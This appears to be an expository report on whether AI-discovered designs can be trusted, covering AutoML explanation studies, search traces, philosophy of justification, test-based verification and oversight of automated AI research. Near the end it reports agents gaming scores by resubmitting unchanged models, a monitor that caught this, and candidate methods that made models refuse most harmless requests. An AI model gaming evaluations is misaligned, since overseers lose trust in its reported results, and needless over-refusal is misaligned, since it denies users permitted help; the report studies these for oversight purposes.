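Researchers met similar problems with automated machine learning, or AutoML, before language models were writing the candidates. An AutoML system typically chooses from standard methods for preparing data and fitting a model, then tunes their settings. Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call for systems that work more closely with people, and distinguish four levels at which users may want an explanation:

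- **The model.** Why does it make the predictions it does?
- **The learning algorithm.** How does training behave, and does it converge?
- **The AutoML system.** Why did it choose a particular component, and how did the settings affect the result?
- **Comparative performance.** Which choices make one AutoML system better than another across many datasets?

An explanation of the model addresses weight opacity, and an explanation of the learning algorithm addresses part of design opacity. A search trace mainly helps explain the AutoML system's choices. But Lindauer and colleagues warn that its data are biased, because a search concentrates on settings that already do well. Suppose a search tries 200 learning rates near 0.001 and only three near 0.1, all with small batches. The trace has plenty of evidence about small adjustments around 0.001, but almost none about whether 0.1 would work with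 larger batches.

People also differ in how much they care about the search. In *XAutoML*, Zöller, Titov and colleagues (2023) asked 36 domain experts, data scientists and AutoML researchers to rank 24 kinds of information by their importance for trusting an AutoML system. Nearly everyone ranked the model's performance highest. The AutoML researchers ranked information about how the system chose its candidates significantly higher than the other groups did.

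Zöller and colleagues then built a tool for exploring AutoML searches and tested it with the same people. One AutoML researcher used it on a search that was supposed to build increasingly complex models. Near the end, the search suddenly shifted to very short ones, and the researcher traced this to a bug in the code. The log already contained the evidence, but the tool made the problem visible in under two minutes.

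The participants rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 5, first after using a standard programming notebook and then after using the tool.

| Statement | Group | Notebook | XAutoML |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would trust a model from AutoML | Everyone | 2.77 | 4.00 |
| I have an idea what happened in the search | Everyone | 2.74 | 3.71 |
| I would trust a model from AutoML | Domain experts | 2.74 | 3.89 |
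| I have an idea what happened in the search | Domain experts | 2.84 | 3.37 |

Among domain experts, trust rose about twice as much as understanding of the search. This could be reasonable, since they also felt they understood the model itself better, and a person may not need to follow a search to judge its result. But their ratings are not a reliable measure of what they knew. Before using the tool, people who knew less about machine learning tended to report a better understanding of the model. When asked what the model did, they often just repeated the task it was supposed to perform.

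A small experiment shows how easily information can increase trust. In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) showed 20 students screenshots from an AutoML system that had produced four models for deciding on loan applications. Three students said they would deploy one of the models after seeing the basic screenshots, and 16 said they would after seeing one extra feature. For half the students, that feature was charts of the input data, and for the other half it was a diagram of how the system constructed new variables from the data.

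The models were no better than before, and the charts didn't show how the system had searched for them. Average trust rose from 3.2 to 4.1 out of 5, and self-rated understanding rose from 3.6 to 4.0. When the students ranked 27 kinds of information by importance for trust, they ranked how the system tuned its settings last. Drozdal and colleagues caution that a highly transparent system isn't necessarily easy to understand.

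An attractive display of a search trace could make engineers more willing to use a design without helping them foresee when it will fail. Developers could check for this by asking them to predict what will happen when a component is removed, and then removing it.

### The limits of a search trace

A trace can be too long to read. In a typical EvoTrace run, the language model produced about 536,000 tokens, or roughly 400,000 words, excluding the prompts. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 27 hours. These runs had only 100 rounds, whereas each run of the search that produced Lion generated at least 200,000 programs. Liang and colleagues tested EvoMaestro on searches of 50 to about 200 programs and acknowledge that it might not work for thousands.

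Most people will therefore depend on summaries by a language model, which Liang and colleagues warn can be plausible but wrong. The model that writes the summary is usually the same kind of model that proposed the edits, so the two may make the same mistakes. If the first model's explanation for an edit is a textbook one that doesn't apply, a second model trained on the same textbooks may well fail to detect the error.

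EvoMaestro also groups programs by the proposer's stated reasoning unless the user chooses to compare their code, so two programs with similar explanations can appear close together even if they work differently. Some of EvoReplay's measurements avoid this problem. For example, it finds reintroduced lines by comparing text, without using a model's judgment.

Outsiders may never see a trace. According to *The Last Human-Written Paper*, no protocol yet preserves the full record of an agent's research as a standard output. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly proposes that publications include a graph of the exact steps an agent took.

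Companies have reason to keep traces private because the discarded ideas could help competitors. The traces are also becoming valuable for guiding new searches. *LabBook* describes Dream-RSI, a system that uses records of completed searches to improve its strategy for the next one.

A published trace can have gaps, too. The format in *XScientist* includes failures and repairs only if the software that ran the experiments recorded them. Its validator checks that the graph is consistent, for instance that every link leads to a real entry, but it can't detect a failed branch that the software didn't save.

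Even a complete trace doesn't explain why a design works. Suppose someone had kept every program and score from the search that found Lion. An engineer could see when the sign function entered the line of programs that led to Lion and which alternatives it beat, and could rerun those comparisons with new random seeds. But the trace wouldn't show the limits on the weights that the Texas team later derived from the rule itself. It would be more useful for answering questions about the alternatives that the search rejected, which few human research teams could answer about their own designs.

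## When testing a design is enough and when its origin matters

A company that wants to use a discovered optimizer can study the search trace or just test the optimizer. Testing is usually quicker, and most users care more about whether a design works than about how anyone found it. Whether they can safely ignore its origin depends on how much they can learn from the tests.

### Discovery and justification

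Philosophers of science have long separated how a person arrives at an idea from how others establish that it is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* dates this separation to the 19th century. Bacon and Newton had described methods that were supposed to both produce knowledge and justify it, so the origin of a result was part of the evidence for it. Later scientists increasingly judged a hypothesis by testing its consequences, and its origin stopped counting as evidence. In the 20th century, arriving at an idea and establishing that it is right became known as the context of discovery and the context of justification, terms often associated with Hans Reichenbach.

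Karl Popper thought that how an idea occurs to someone might interest psychologists but had no bearing on whether it was justified. On this view, if the three lines of Lion had come to an engineer in a dream, the same experiments would have supported them equally well.

Popper also doubted that logic could be applied to invention. Since the 1970s, many philosophers have disagreed and treated discovery as reasoning that people can study and improve. But they accept that even a good method of finding ideas doesn't guarantee that the ideas are correct. A logged design search is a form of discovery that people can analyze in detail, which answers Popper's doubt about invention but not the argument about justification.

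A design's origin does matter in one respect if a search produced it, because the same evaluator guides the search and supplies the first evidence for the result. A benchmark score is probably too high if the search used that benchmark to select the design, but neither the code nor the score shows whether it did. People therefore need to know which tests the search used, unless they write a new test after the search has finished. They don't need to know why the search made each edit.

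### Trust without explanation

Computational reliabilism is the view that people can be justified in trusting a computation they can't follow, provided it is reliable. Durán and Formanek developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2018) and named four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán extends the view to algorithms in *Beyond transparency* (2025). An algorithm is reliable if it tends to give true outputs, and people can establish this without looking inside it.

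But a high test score isn't enough. Durán discusses a neural network from 2016 that two computer scientists trained on about 1,850 identity photos to distinguish criminals from other people. It was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result wasn't just overfitting. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in accepted science connects criminality to the shape of a face.

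Computational reliabilism treats an algorithm's origin as relevant. Durán's indicators of reliability include how people specified, coded and maintained the algorithm, and how well they built scientific knowledge into it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds another indicator, complementarity, which usually means that a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. A newly discovered optimizer lacks some of this support because nobody chose its terms based on a theory, so it needs more support from tests and experience.

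Engineers could apply the view to design search by asking either whether an optimizer reliably trains good models or whether the search reliably finds good optimizers. In the second case, a design's origin is a reason to trust it. If a company has used 50 designs from one search system and 48 still work well a year later, the next design deserves some trust before anyone tests it, even if nobody understands the search. But if all 50 were scheduling rules, the record is weak evidence that an optimizer from the same system will work well. Durán warns that reliability can be local. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the US market, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

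Doboszewski and Elder suggest conditions under which astronomers can rely on opaque software. Its training data should cover a wide range of physically plausible cases, its users should keep track of possible biases, and they should first test it where other methods have already given answers. They describe a network that could estimate the density of matter in the universe to within about 10% from a single simulated galaxy, but failed when the galaxy came from a different family of simulations than the training data. For an optimizer, the testing condition would mean first using it on models that engineers have already trained successfully in other ways.

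### Reasons to ask for more than a good record

Creel agrees that a record of success matters but gives two reasons to keep seeking transparency. Scientists who want to explain how something works have to identify its parts and how they affect one another, which they can't do from inputs and outputs alone. Transparency also helps people detect errors when they have no independent way to check a result. At the Large Hadron Collider, software keeps only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. If it wrongly discards an unusual collision, physicists can't discover the mistake by examining the ones it kept.

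Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, considers careful validation more useful than explaining mechanisms, and warns that a technical explanation can be a just-so story that makes a faulty system look sound. But Kroll also argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody decided that it was fit for a purpose and should be able to give reasons for that decision. In Kroll's view, policy should require whoever made the decision to disclose their assumptions, choices and grounds for thinking the system adequate. Kroll calls it malpractice to make that decision without adequate grounds.

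For example, a lender's model might learn that well-dressed applicants repay their loans more often. This may be true, but dressing well doesn't make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant could easily buy a suit to get approved. Kroll would expect the lender to find and reject such a rule before using the model.

Kroll's approach suits automated design well. A company can't interview the author of a discovered optimizer, but its own staff chose the evaluator, defined the search space and decided where to use the result. They can answer for these choices without reconstructing the search. Besides showing that the optimizer scored best, they need a reason to believe that the score covers what matters, which is much easier to find for some designs than for others.

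### Proofs and reference tests

The most complete check of a design is a formal proof. For example, the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, normally takes about n log n operations for n data points. A search might return a method that takes fewer, along with a proof that it always gives the right answer and never exceeds a stated number of operations.

A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, can check every step of a proof that a method is correct. It would accept the same proof from a person, an AI system or a random text generator, so the method's origin has no bearing on whether it is correct. People still have to read the theorem to confirm that it means what they think it means. A theorem about the number of arithmetic operations in a simplified model doesn't show that a program based on the method would run faster on a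 real chip, where moving data also takes time, so engineers would have to measure the program's speed.

A kernel, such as one for matrix multiplication, usually gets a weaker check. Engineers run it alongside a slower version that they trust and compare the outputs. They have to allow small differences, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. Suppose a new kernel passes 1,000 tests on random inputs. If it fails on a fraction p of such inputs, the probability of passing every test is

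P(pass all 1,000) = (1 − p)^1000

The chance that the kernel passes every test drops below 5% once its failure rate, p, exceeds about 0.3%. A higher failure rate is therefore unlikely, but a training run that uses the kernel a million times could still contain about 3,000 wrong results.

Even this limit applies only to inputs like those in the tests. Suppose the kernel processes matrices in blocks of 128 columns and mishandles any columns left over. It will pass every test on matrices with 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 columns, because these are all multiples of 128. An engineer who notices the block size in the code will know to try 1,000 columns. The engineer can devise this better test by understanding the design, without knowing how the search found it.

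### Training recipes that reduce misbehavior

A training recipe can affect everything a model does, and there is no reference model to compare the result with. Engineers have to rely on benchmarks, each of which measures a small part of the model's behavior.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports several tests of discovered recipes of this kind. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten faults out of small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed could train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents were not allowed to train on benchmark data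 or copy answers from a stronger model.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 0.5 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.08 on another, the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.08) = 0.2, compared with an ordinary average of 0.29. If the model doesn't improve on one of the benchmarks, the overall score is zero, so a method can't win by doing well on just one.

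According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out results to choose which methods to test further. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The last test used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents conversations to provoke a fault and an AI judge scores the model's behavior. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and conversation length. This result is the strongest evidence in the study because nobody had used Petri to select these methods.

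For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours but could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, so it was probably partly due to luck.

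According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one, and both relied on the same core idea of training the model to give the same honest answer whether or not someone pressures it to lie.

### What the tests could not settle

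These tests show that the methods reduce the faults they target, in new situations and in somewhat larger models. They give much less assurance about side effects. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a longer account of the study, describes checks of each trained model's general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. Because each test had only 200 to 300 questions, a model could pass despite a drop of about 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it would be surprising if all ten were.

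The researchers caught another side effect because they had expected it. In a follow-up experiment on jailbreaks, agents optimized for a single benchmark, and an extra check rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones 28.6%. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Without the check, the agents' best methods would have been ones that made the model refuse too much. The researchers had no similar check for political bias, or for whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

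If people know why a method is supposed to work, they have a better idea of what else to check. The agents had to write a short paper about each method before seeing its results. The best deception method trained the model on pairs of passages that differed only in whether one statement was true. The model had to correct the false statement but continue normally from the true one. The agent explained that a simpler method might teach the model to contradict any text, and so to ignore ordinary instructions too. Someone who reads this explanation might test whether the trained model disputes true statements, which the deception score alone gives no reason to do. The explanation also implies that the model should still follow instructions, yet deception was one of the five faults with the largest drops in instruction following. Either the true passages didn't fully prevent the problem or something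 else in the method caused the drop.

A monitor, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, rejected methods whose code did not match the written description. This check confirmed what each method did, but not the agent's explanation of why it worked. To learn more about the causes, Chen and colleagues repeated the search on sycophancy with restrictions on what the agents could use.

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
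|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuning with self-distillation, any permitted data | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

In self-distillation, a model learns to match its own better answers. Most of the improvement came from adding this objective, and better data made little difference. The experiment covers one fault and one model, with a single search for each row, but it shows that people can use new experiments to find out why a method works, without reconstructing how an agent arrived at it.

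Cheating was harder to detect from results. After the runs, a monitor examined the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that random variation would raise its score. One such resubmission reached the top three for its fault, and only the agent's record showed that the score did not reflect an improved model.

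In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But this time the agent was optimizing the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

### What people overseeing automated research need

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, with participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants expected automated research to produce fewer results that people can readily understand and to leave less time for reviewing them, partly because competition pushes companies to move fast.

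They disagreed about how far automation will go. One group expected AI to take over a growing share of research and speed up its own improvement, until human understanding of the process falls toward zero. The other expected progress to level off while people are still closely involved. That group argued that AI has so far automated tasks that are unusually easy to specify and score, and that the remaining tasks are different. Design search is a good example of a task that is easy to specify and score, because it can't run without an automatic score.

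Part of the second group's case rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 80% of the work goes 100 times faster, research as a whole goes only 4.8 times faster, because people still do the other 20% at the old pace. If some of that 20% is human review, a company can speed up its research by reviewing less.

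Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the dispute soon, because each side can explain away unwelcome results. If AI systems struggle with a task, those who expect fast progress can blame poor software tools that will soon improve. If AI automates another task, those who expect a plateau can say it was an easy one. Most participants nevertheless agreed that extreme acceleration is possible and worth preparing for, and that outsiders need better information. They wanted to know the size of the tasks that companies delegate to AI, and how often people review the work or intervene in it. They disagreed about whether disclosure should be mandatory. Some with government experience said that companies already share information informally, and that strict legal requirements could make them more guarded.

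*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because AI agents leave extensive logs and companies can monitor them continuously, which would be unacceptable for human staff. It could also widen the gap if agents produce more work than people can check, or if researchers who no longer write code lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

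Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements, including how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems' mistakes get past human review. The second would be especially informative but takes the most effort, because someone has to recheck finished work for errors that the reviewers missed.

If a reviewer spent half an hour on each of the 1,601 methods in the alignment study, reading them all would take about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. A reviewer who read only the ten winning methods would finish in five hours but miss all 39 cases of cheating, because none involved a winning method.
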